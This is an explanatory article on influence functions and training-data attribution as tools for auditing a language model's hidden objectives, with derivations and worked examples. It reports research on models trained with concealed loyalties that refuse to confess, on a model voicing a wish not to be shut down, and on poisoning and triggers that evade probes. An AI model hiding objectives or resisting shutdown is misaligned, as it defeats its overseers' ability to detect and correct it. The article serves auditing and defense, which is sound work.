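# Influence functions and training-data attribution for tracing a model's objectives

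## What training-data attribution asks

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior of a machine-learning model. Its best-known tool is the influence function, a formula from classical statistics that researchers have adapted to large language models, whose training sets contain billions of documents. Developers use attribution to debug datasets and choose training data. In AI safety, an auditor who suspects that a model is pursuing an unintended goal can use attribution to try to trace the suspicious behavior to the data that produced it.

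Suppose a model recommends one company's products more often than their merits would explain when users ask which bank or browser to choose. An auditor wants to know which training documents caused this. Searching the training data for praise of the company may well turn up nothing. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 language models about brands in 42 product categories. In 26 of the categories, the brand that models most often recommended differed from the one they most often gave when asked simply to name a brand. For example, they named Nike but recommended Brooks, and named Google but recommended DuckDuckGo. Parikh then searched 260,000 of the training examples that seemed to be responsible in one open model for requests for advice in those categories. The answer marked as better named the recommended brand first in only three of them.

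### How training leaves its mark

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The loss measures how poor those predictions are. For ordinary text, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the loss. The gradient of the loss is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change. Training computes this gradient on a small batch of examples, moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. All the examples affect the same parameters, and the trained model contains no record of which example changed which parameter. Attribution is the attempt to reconstruct that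 record after training.

Training proceeds in stages, each with a different kind of example. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates this well because its developers released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for the whole process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in nearly six trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, followed by shorter runs on selected data and long documents. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same kind of loss to sample conversations, so that the model learns to answer requests. In preference training, each example is a pair of answers to one request, with one marked as better. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to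 the worse one.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to build Olmo 3, describes this stage as two workloads, a generator that produces the answers and a trainer that uses them to update the model. The model therefore learns from text that did not exist before the run began.

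Parikh's brand study shows why an auditor should care about the training stages. Before any fine-tuning, the pretrained version of Tulu 3, another open model, continued the phrase "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, while "A well-known web browser is" led to Chrome in 10. Pretraining had already associated the recommended brand with the language of advice. Supervised fine-tuning mostly didn't change the choice. Preference training then raised the probability of the picked brand over the more famous one by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points in the three models that Parikh could follow stage by stage. (The stage responsible is less certain for the smallest Olmo model, whose sampled answers, rather than its probabilities, shifted during reinforcement learning.) The question "Which data did this?" can therefore have two correct answers, the data that supplied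 an association and the data that made the model more likely to express it.

Sometimes a behavior comes largely from a reward rather than a training document. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Staff compared outputs from reinforcement learning with and without the creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit also spread to conversations without that setting, and a search of the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, found many more mentions of goblins. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which a reward favored the habit and developers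 then reused the model's own outputs as training data. The investigators could search for a rare word, which an auditor studying slanted recommendations usually can't do.

### A behavior and a hidden objective

A behavior is something a model observably does on some range of inputs, such as recommending one bank. A hidden objective is a goal the model pursues that its developers did not intend and cannot see from ordinary use. The two are easy to confuse because an objective is visible only through behaviors, and the same behavior is compatible with several objectives or with none. A model might recommend the bank because it was trained on a lot of favorable text about it, or because graders happened to like answers of that type. It might also, in whatever sense a model can have goals, be trying to advance the bank's interests.

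These explanations predict different behavior in other situations. A habit of recommending a product should appear mainly when users ask for recommendations. A goal of helping the company would also affect how the model summarizes a lawsuit against the company, or how well it writes code for a competitor.

Parikh's results show how much the wider pattern can change the interpretation of a behavior. Loyalty to the developer does not seem to be a general rule, though Anthropic's models alone would suggest it. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, they named the company's own Claude in 92% of their answers, against 15% for models from other laboratories. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did. The broader shift in recommendations was not really about brands either. When asked to choose a sauce, the smallest Olmo model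 gave pesto a probability of 5% after pretraining and 67% after preference training. Parikh suspects that models picked up a general taste from the models that judged which answers were better. Tulu 3 provides some support for this, since GPT-4o was its only judge and preference training moved its picks toward GPT-4o's own favorites by 8 points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14, and it relies on a later version of GPT-4o than the one that did the judging.

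Asking a model about its goals is unlikely to establish what they are. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for auditors to practice on, each with one of 14 implanted behaviors, and trained them not to confess when questioned. Some of the behaviors, such as self-promotion, appear in ordinary replies, and an automated investigator found these reliably just by chatting. Others, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, may surface only in specific contexts and are much closer to a hidden objective. Across all the models, the investigator identified the implanted behavior in 35.5% of runs with chat access alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Attribution instead starts from a behavior that someone has already noticed and can measure, and searches for the training data behind it. Concluding that an objective connects several such behaviors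 requires a further inference.

### The ideal answer and its price

In principle there is a direct way to find out what a document did: train the model again without it. The resulting change is the leave-one-out effect. Let D be the training set, z one example in it, and θ(D) the parameters that training on D produces. Let φ be the query, a differentiable measurement of the behavior in question that takes higher values when there is more of the behavior. Then

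leave-one-out effect of z = φ(θ(D)) − φ(θ(D without z)).

For the model that favors one company, φ might be the log-probability that it names the company when a user asks for advice. A positive effect means the document increased the steering, and a negative effect means the document reduced it. *STRIDE* (2026), which proposes an attribution method that needs less compute, calls actual retraining of this kind the most rigorous way to answer the question.

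Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that even under this ideal, influence has no definite value until one fixes the behavior to measure, the change to make to the example, and the training process that turns this change into a new model. On an image classifier simple enough for them to calculate influence exactly, removing an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of the training data. Because training is partly random, their definition also averages over repeated runs, which multiplies the computation.

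Retraining a model once for each training document is already impractical. Ettinger and colleagues report that producing the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The pretraining mix contains 3.87 billion documents, so one retraining per document would take the same cluster about 590 million years and cost more than $10 quadrillion. An auditor could skip some of the tuning runs, but this would save little because pretraining and the runs that directly follow it took 47 of the 56 days.

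Restricting the search to one late stage of training greatly reduces the cost, but it remains too high. A preference-training job for the same model took at most 18 hours on 64 chips, or roughly $2,300. Repeating it for each of 260,000 preference pairs would cost up to $600 million, excluding any subsequent reinforcement learning. Practical methods therefore estimate the effect from the existing model. Influence functions do this by combining gradients with information about the curvature of the loss.

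Leave-one-out effects can miss the influence of redundant data, however much compute is available. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, note that dozens of differently worded articles may state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. A model trained without one of them would probably still learn the fact, so each article has an effect near zero even though together they taught it. A model's slant toward one company could also come from many redundant documents.

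### Resembling, supporting and causing

In this field, attribution aims to find the training texts that caused a model's output. A text caused the output if training without it would have made the output less likely. Two other relations often go by the same name. A text can resemble the output by sharing its words or topic, or it can support the output by giving a reader who trusts the text reason to accept the output's claim.

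Resemblance is by far the easiest to establish. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds verbatim matches for parts of an earlier Olmo model's response among 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, in about four and a half seconds. They warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the response, or even as evidence for it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the terms corroborative attribution, for support, and contributive attribution, for causation. A corroborating source need not come from the training data. A consumer magazine that ranks the favored company's bank first would support the model's recommendation even if the model had never trained on it.

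*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurement of the gap. For some 5,400 factual prompts, the researchers searched all 365 million passages of an 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining data with BM25, a standard keyword search, and with TrackStar, their own gradient-based method. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, with a ranking score of 0.687 against TrackStar's 0.338 (a score of 1 would mean that such a passage always came first). To measure how the retrieved passages affect the model, the researchers gave it one extra training step on each passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The average gain was 0.83% for BM25's passages and 2.11% for TrackStar's.

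Many of the influential passages did not state the fact. For a question about one man's native language, the top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess. Adding a step at the end of training is different from removing a passage and retraining from scratch, so these figures are only indirect evidence about leave-one-out effects. They do show that the most influential text is often not the text that best supports the fact.

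The gap seems to narrow as models improve. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's influential passages stated the relevant fact more often for models with more parameters and more training. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports a related change, using a response in which a model expressed a wish not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For one with 52 billion, they dealt with survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. If this pattern holds, the relevant texts for larger models will be related to the models' behavior in meaning but share less of its wording, so a keyword search will miss more of them.

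Attribution methods can mistake resemblance for cause. Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts and added decoy documents that copied the format of the test questions but contained nothing relevant to the answers. With the decoys present, TRAK, a well-known gradient-based method, recovered almost none of the documents that had taught the facts. Tests without such decoys can hide the problem. *DATE-LM* (2025), another benchmark, criticizes earlier fact-tracing tests because the correct documents tended to share words with the question, so simple text search could score well. *DataDignity* (2026), which ranks candidate source documents for a model's response, treats a high rank as evidence for a human to inspect and warns against taking it as proof that the document caused the response.

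### What the auditor must have

The auditor needs the training data, since a method can only score the examples it is given. For a model that has gone through every stage of training, this data includes documents, conversations, preference pairs, and the answers the model generated during reinforcement learning, along with their scores. The auditor also needs the weights to compute gradients, so chat access is not enough. Some methods track the course of training and need checkpoints saved along the way. Confirming a result by retraining also requires the training code and a budget.

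Few people outside the developer have all of this. Many companies publish a model's weights but keep its data private, which is why much of the research uses fully open models such as Olmo 3. A substitute corpus only partly makes up for missing data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examines models whose pretraining data is not public, so it searches an open collection of similar text. This search could identify the kind of content that may have shaped the models, but could not show that they had trained on the particular documents it found. The direct test, adding or filtering such documents during training, was beyond the study's computing budget.

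The gradient of φ covers every parameter that affects the measured behavior, so the auditor does not need to know which pattern of activations represents the model's preference for the company.

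## How an influence function estimates an example's effect

An influence function estimates how fast the measured behavior would change if an example were given slightly more or less weight in training. Because this change is smaller than removing the example, calculus can provide the estimate without retraining, using one trained model, its training data and the derivatives of the loss.

### From robust statistics to neural networks

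Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how far a few unusual observations can distort an estimate. A single extreme value can greatly change an average but barely changes a median. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, made this comparison precise by treating an estimator as a function of the data and studying essentially its first derivative. Other statisticians in the 1970s and 1980s used similar tools to find the observations that most affected a regression, usually in very small datasets.

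*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to modern machine learning. In one demonstration, which resembles an audit, Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would soon return to the hospital. The original data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, leaving four, of whom three had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. This problem was not apparent from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. It was apparent from the influence scores, because for a child the model had got wrong, each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

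### Deriving the formula

Let the training set contain n examples, and let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the parameters are θ. Training searches for the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ).

Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters become a function of that weight:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes J(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ).

At a minimum the gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. For every small ε, therefore,

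∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term becomes H · dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian of J, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in each direction. The second term leaves only ∇ℓ(z), because the rest of it still carries a factor of ε and vanishes. This gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

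That is the rate at which the parameters move as z gains weight. The auditor wants to know about the query φ, the measurement of the behavior. By the chain rule, φ changes at a rate equal to its own gradient multiplied by the movement of the parameters:

I(z) = dφ/dε = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The raised T means the two lists of numbers on either side are multiplied entry by entry and summed. I(z) is the influence score of z. A positive score means extra weight on z raises φ, so the example promotes the behavior, and a negative score means it works against the behavior. Each example has a weight of 1/n in J, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n. Removing z therefore changes φ by about −I(z)/n. The leave-one-out effect is φ for the model trained with z minus φ for the model trained without it, so it is about I(z)/n.

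Published formulas differ in sign, which makes scores easy to misread. Koh and Liang take φ to be the loss on a test example, so a positive score in their formula means the training example made the prediction worse. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) also use the loss, but they consider reducing an example's weight, which removes the minus sign. A positive score in their formula therefore means the example helped. When φ is the log-probability of an answer, as for the model that favors one bank, I(z) has the same sign as the score in *Under the Influence*, because a higher log-probability means a lower loss.

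### What each factor does

The gradient ∇ℓ(z) describes how training on the example would change the parameters. It is large when the model predicts the example badly and close to zero when the model predicts it almost perfectly, so surprising examples tend to have more influence. The gradient ∇φ describes which parameter changes would alter the behavior. An example that strongly affects parameters with no bearing on the choice of bank will usually get a low score.

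The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for how much the rest of the training data limits the effect of a single example. If the loss curves steeply in some direction, moving the parameters that way would worsen the predictions on many other examples, so a single example can't shift them far. In a nearly flat direction, the other examples constrain the parameters less, so a gradient of the same size moves them much further. An article about an obscure bank can therefore influence what a model says about its subject more than a similar article about a famous bank can.

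Koh and Liang left out this factor, H⁻¹, when estimating influence for a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 then appeared to help the classifier recognize a particular 7, though many of those images made recognition worse.

### A worked example

The smallest useful case is fitting a single number θ to the data 1, 1 and 4. Let the loss on a data point x be ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the fit is 2. Let φ be θ itself, which makes ∇φ equal to 1. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so H is also 1. For the data point 4, the gradient of the loss is 2 − 4 = −2, and

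I(4) = −(1)(1)(−2) = 2.

The formula predicts that dropping the 4 will shift the fit by −2/3. The mean of the remaining points is 1, so the true shift is −1.

For n data points with mean m, the formula predicts that dropping a point x shifts the mean by (m − x)/n, while the true shift is (m − x)/(n − 1). The prediction has the right direction but is only (n − 1)/n of the true size, which is 67% for three data points and 99.9% for a thousand.

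The estimate falls short because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, including the part that came from the dropped example. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, compare the influence function with a single Newton step, which uses only the curvature of the remaining data. For a quadratic loss like this one, the Newton step is exact. The two remaining points supply two thirds of the curvature, and −0.67 divided by two thirds is −1. But researchers rarely use Newton steps at scale because each removal needs a new inverse, while an influence function can use one inverse for all removals.

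The error can matter even with a large dataset if the model has about as many parameters as examples, or more, because one unusual example can then supply much of the curvature in some direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples in this situation, even for models as simple as logistic regression. They also describe a data-poisoning attack that ordinary influence functions would miss, but that could be detected by rescaling the scores, which takes little extra compute. Fine-tuning a model with billions of parameters on a few hundred thousand examples involves far more parameters than examples, so an auditor should not treat a score from such a run as the actual size of an effect.

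### How neural networks break the assumptions

Fitting a mean meets nearly all of the derivation's requirements. Some practical models, such as logistic regression, come close, but neural networks depart from the derivation at every step. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it leaving out, one at a time, each of the 500 images that the formula ranked most influential for one test image. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

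The derivation assumes the model is at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradient is zero. Developers usually stop training a large network before it gets there, to save computation or to keep it from overfitting. If someone then removes an example and resumes training, much of the resulting change comes from the additional training rather than the removal. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports poor results in most of its tests and gives uncertain convergence during fine-tuning as one of the reasons.

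The inverse H⁻¹ also exists only if the loss curves in every direction, and the minimum is unique only if it curves upward in all of them. In large networks the loss is flat in many directions, so many parameter settings fit the data equally well and H has no inverse. In other directions the loss curves downward. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found a curvature of about −5 in the most downward direction of an image classifier. Dividing by a negative number reverses the sign of that direction's contribution, so an example's estimated effect can be the opposite of its real effect.

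A derivative describes very small changes. One document among billions has a small weight, but training can amplify a small difference. Schioppa and colleagues showed that two runs with slightly different losses drift apart, and in their experiments the distance grew faster than linearly with the number of steps. They consider this the most serious of the problems they examined. The lack of convexity matters less, since they proved that a nearby solution usually still exists after a small change to the loss, and that the formula approximates it, although retraining isn't guaranteed to reach that solution. They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited amount of further fine-tuning, but not of retraining in general.

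Finally, the formula treats the effect of removing a group as the sum of its members' effects. In the worked example, the scores of the two 1s add up to a predicted rise of 0.67 in the fit, but dropping both actually raises it by 2.

### Damping

The usual remedy for flat directions is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction. The formula becomes

I(z) = −∇φᵀ (H + λ·Id)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

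where Id is the identity matrix. In a direction with curvature h, the formula now divides by h + λ instead of h. Suppose that λ is 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used for a small neural network. Where the curvature is 1, the multiplier drops only from 1 to 0.99. Where it is 0.0001, the multiplier drops from 10,000 to 99. Damping thus leaves the well-determined directions almost alone and prevents the nearly flat ones from dominating the score.

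Adding λ works poorly when the curvature is strongly negative. The image classifier with a curvature of −5 would need λ above 5, but Schioppa and colleagues considered values around 0.0001 reasonable in those experiments. Researchers therefore often replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters. For the usual loss functions, G never has negative curvature, so adding any positive λ makes it invertible. EK-FAC approximates G layer by layer, which makes the inversion practical for large language models.

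Damping also changes what the score means, because adding λ has the same effect as adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖², for moving away from the trained parameters. A larger λ keeps the hypothetical new model closer to the existing one. If λ is very large, the curvature hardly matters and the score reduces to the similarity between the two gradients. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as λ increases. Two auditors who choose different values can get different rankings from the same model and data, so any report of the results should include λ.

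### The question the formula really answers

By 2022 several research groups had found that influence scores for neural networks often failed to predict what happened on retraining. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured five sources of this mismatch. Leave-one-out retraining starts from fresh parameters, whereas the formula covers only the neighborhood of the trained ones. Damping keeps the model near its current state, but retraining does not. The trained model has usually not converged. The other two are true approximation errors, one from replacing a curve with a straight line and the other from computing the inverse inexactly.

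Across tasks ranging from simple regression to a two-layer language model, the starting point, the damping and the lack of convergence accounted for most of the mismatch. The approximation errors were much smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula instead gives a fairly accurate estimate of how the trained model would change if one example counted less, while the model's parameters and its predictions on the training data stayed close to their current values.

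They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. In the notation used here, with θˢ for the parameters at which training stopped, it is the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The last term is the damping penalty. Dᵢ, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the network's output on training example i has moved from its current output. For common losses, minimizing the sum of these terms is equivalent to training the network on its own current predictions instead of the original labels. The existing parameters therefore minimize the objective when ε is zero, even if training stopped early. Differentiating as before gives the damped formula with G in place of H.

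To compare the two questions, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen training images, one at a time, and recorded how the loss on test images changed. The table gives the rank correlation between the formula's predictions and each of three versions of the true answer, for five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. A value of 1 means the formula ranked the deleted images in exactly the right order.

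| Network | Retrained from scratch | Trained further from the existing parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations with retraining from scratch are no better than chance, but they probably understate the formula's accuracy, because there were only twenty deletions and removing one random image has a tiny effect compared with the ordinary variation between training runs. Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 for a small neural network under easier conditions, in which they tested the 100 images with the highest influence and continued training from the existing parameters.

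In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) give another reason not to dismiss the formula. Unrolled differentiation computes an example's effect by differentiating through the whole training run. They proved that, under certain conditions, this effect approaches the influence function as training continues, except for a component in the flat directions. The proof does not require a convex loss. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training. However, the proof assumes a long run with shrinking steps that settles into a minimum, and developers rarely train large language models that far.

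### Whether an auditor should mind

The difference matters fairly little for identifying documents that may have caused a behavior. An auditor who wants to know why a model favors one bank can learn a lot from finding which documents support that preference in the current model. Bae and colleagues point out that other common uses, such as finding mislabeled examples, do not depend on exact retraining either. They consider the formula's treatment of unconverged models an advantage because it leaves out the effect of extra training. The local question is also close to the one a developer faces when repairing a model without retraining it from scratch. Schioppa and colleagues corrected individual mistakes in text and image models with only a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples.

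The difference matters much more for a claim about origins, such as "without these documents, the model would never have acquired this preference." *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023), the technical paper behind Anthropic's comparison of models that resist being shut down, predicts that the local formula will miss events such as the formation of complex circuits or a wholesale reorganization of a model's internal representations. Some hidden objectives might arise this way. The finished model may predict the documents that set off such a change early in training almost perfectly. Their gradients, and therefore their scores, would then be close to zero, even if the model would have turned out quite differently without them. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a document didn't contribute to an objective, though a high score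 is a good reason to remove the document and retrain.

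## Why the method need not know how an objective is encoded

Most tools for finding a hidden objective in a network examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing a text. A linear probe is a classifier trained on labeled activations. It adds up the activations using learned weights, so it can detect information only if some direction in the space of activations tracks it. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and describes the activations as a sum of a few of them. Both tools can miss an objective that the network stores in some other form. Influence functions avoid this problem because their formula does not refer to any representation.

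### Directions, and an exception

Looking for directions is a reasonable strategy. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports attempts to read the answers to 12 tasks from the intermediate layers of six models. The model's own output layer, applied early, could read the answer in 61 of the 72 cases, and a slightly adjusted version could read one more. A small nonlinear network recovered the answer in another five, and no decoder worked in the last five.

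An encoding that looks nonlinear may also turn out to be linear. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers looked for the state of the board inside a model that played Othello. Linear probes made many errors and nonlinear ones had an error rate of 1.7%, but later researchers found linear probes that worked.

A very small network provides a well-documented exception. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of network that reads one token at a time and stores its memory in a single list of numbers, the hidden state. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. Networks with only 48 and 64 numbers in the hidden state repeated 95% and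 97% of the sequences perfectly. The larger network has roughly 29,000 parameters.

These networks used the same direction for a token in every position and encoded the position by magnitude. In a simplified version, the network writes the first token at full strength, the second at a tenth and the third at a hundredth. To repeat the sequence, it outputs the strongest token, receives that output as its next input and subtracts it from the hidden state, which leaves the next token as the strongest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. A linear probe for "the second token is 7" fails because the signal along the direction for 7 is ten times stronger when 7 comes first.

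To test this explanation, the researchers edited the hidden state to replace individual tokens. In the two small networks, edits that assumed a separate set of directions for each position almost never produced the intended sequence, while edits that scaled the token's direction to suit its position worked 83% and 87% of the time. Linear probes failed on the 64-number networks, and so did nonlinear probes that predicted the whole sequence at once. A probe that removed one layer at a time was 98% accurate.

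The exception is narrow. Ordinary linear edits succeeded 91% of the time when the hidden state had 512 numbers and 100% of the time when it had 1,024. Csordás and colleagues did not test Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, though they suspect that the need to fit many features into limited space could produce similar codes there. The networks they tested also had nothing resembling an objective. The experiment shows that training can produce a code that standard tools miss, but it does not show how often hidden objectives take such a form.

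More powerful probes may not solve the problem. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that a nonlinear probe can memorize its training examples and still fail on new ones. If the trigger for a hidden behavior is complex enough to look random to any efficient test, no probe can learn to recognize it from a practical number of samples. Nonlinear probes may still detect simpler triggers that linear probes miss.

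### The argument from the definition

The leave-one-out effect of a document depends only on the training data, the training procedure and the behavior φ, so its definition does not refer to how the model represents an objective.

If φ measures the model's outputs, it depends on the parameters only through the outputs they produce. Two networks that respond identically to every prompt have the same φ, even if one stores its preference for a bank as a direction and the other as a magnitude. An auditor with unlimited computing power could therefore measure every document's effect by retraining and comparing outputs, without looking at activations. The encoding might change how much the network learns from a document, but the effect measured by retraining would already include that change.

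Influence functions replace the retraining with gradients, which do not require decoding either. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, applies the chain rule to each operation in the network, regardless of what the intermediate numbers mean. For the small GRU, φ could be the log-probability that it correctly repeats a 7 in second place. Computing φ runs the network's own decoder, which removes the first token before reading the second, and the gradient passes back through the same steps, whereas a probe has to learn that decoding procedure from scratch.

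An auditor loses this advantage if the query depends on knowing how the objective is encoded. For example, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) builds queries from a probe's direction or a sparse autoencoder's feature, which someone must find first.

### Rewriting the parameters

The exact formula also gives the same score when someone describes the same model with different parameters. Suppose the old parameters θ are a smooth, invertible function of new parameters γ. Let J here be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones, rather than the average loss. By the chain rule, every gradient g becomes Jᵀg. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, show that the Hessian at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ. The influence score in the new parameters is therefore

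−(Jᵀ∇φ)ᵀ (JᵀHJ)⁻¹ (Jᵀ∇ℓ(z)) = −∇φᵀ J J⁻¹ H⁻¹ (Jᵀ)⁻¹ Jᵀ ∇ℓ(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Every J cancels. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) states the requirements as a stationary point, where the gradient of the training loss is zero, and an invertible Hessian, so the model need not be at the best possible minimum.

Some changes of this kind alter the activations as well as the parameters. For example, doubling the numbers that one part of a network passes to another and halving the weights that multiply them would leave the outputs the same, and should leave the scores the same too. But this property does not apply when comparing an onion-coded network with a separately trained network that has a linear code, because the two probably compute different functions. Only the argument from the definition covers that case.

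### Where the cancellation fails

Practical methods change the formula in ways that break the cancellation. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 1 in each and no interaction between them. The gradient of φ is (1, 1). The gradient of the loss is (−3, 0) for document A and (0, −2) for document B. Expressing the second parameter in units twice as large doubles its derivatives and quadruples its curvature.

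| Matrix used in the formula | Scores of A and B before | Scores of A and B after |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Identity matrix | 3 and 2 | 3 and 8 |
| Hessian plus damping, λ = 1 | 1.5 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.6 |

With either shortcut, B overtakes A although the model has not changed.

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix leaves only the similarity between two gradients. This saves a lot of computation, and Kowal and colleagues describe it as common, with mixed results. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows how arbitrary the gradients can be in a Transformer. Each attention head, a component that determines which earlier tokens to use, multiplies a "query" by a "key" (an unrelated use of the word query). Doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves every output unchanged, but it halves the query gradients and doubles the key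 gradients. The query weights' contribution to a similarity score then falls to a quarter, and the key weights' contribution quadruples.

Kim rescaled heads this way in 66 tests on text classifiers and ranked them by gradient size. In the median test, only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three after rescaling. Kim tested uses such as deciding which heads to delete, not influence scores. Many of the rescalings were also larger than the imbalances found in public models. Still, some tools that compress models for release rescale weights like this, so an auditor could get different similarity scores for the original and compressed versions of a model even when both behave identically.

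Damping fails for a related reason. It penalizes movement away from the trained parameters, and the size of a movement depends on the parameters' units. Also converting the damping term, from λ·Id to λJᵀJ, would restore the cancellation, but the auditor would have to decide which parameters count as the original ones. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018), which concerns training rather than attribution, damps each parameter in proportion to its curvature. This would keep the scores in the example above at 1.5 and 1, but changes that mix parameters could still alter them.

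Auditors usually can't avoid damping, because the loss of a large network has flat directions. Kim's rescaling moves along one of them, unless training also penalized large weights. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes using a damped Gauss-Newton matrix as standard practice. Damping makes the scores auditors use only approximately independent of the choice of parameters. The approximation is good in directions where the curvature is much larger than λ and poor in nearly flat ones.

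### Stopping early, and the Gauss-Newton matrix

Stopping training before a minimum causes a separate problem, even without damping. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, shows that a change of parameters then turns the Hessian H into JᵀHJ plus an extra term, the gradient of the average loss multiplied by the second derivatives of the change. The extra term vanishes if the gradient is zero or if the change is linear, as in a change of units, so only nonlinear changes cause this problem.

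For example, suppose we fit θ to the data 1, 1 and 4 as before, but training stops at θ = 3 instead of continuing to 2. The formula gives the data point 4 a score of 1. If we write θ as e^γ, the derivative of θ with respect to γ is 3, so the gradients of φ and of that point's loss become 3 and −3. The Hessian becomes 9 + 3 = 12, where the 3 is the extra term, and the score drops to 9/12 = 0.75.

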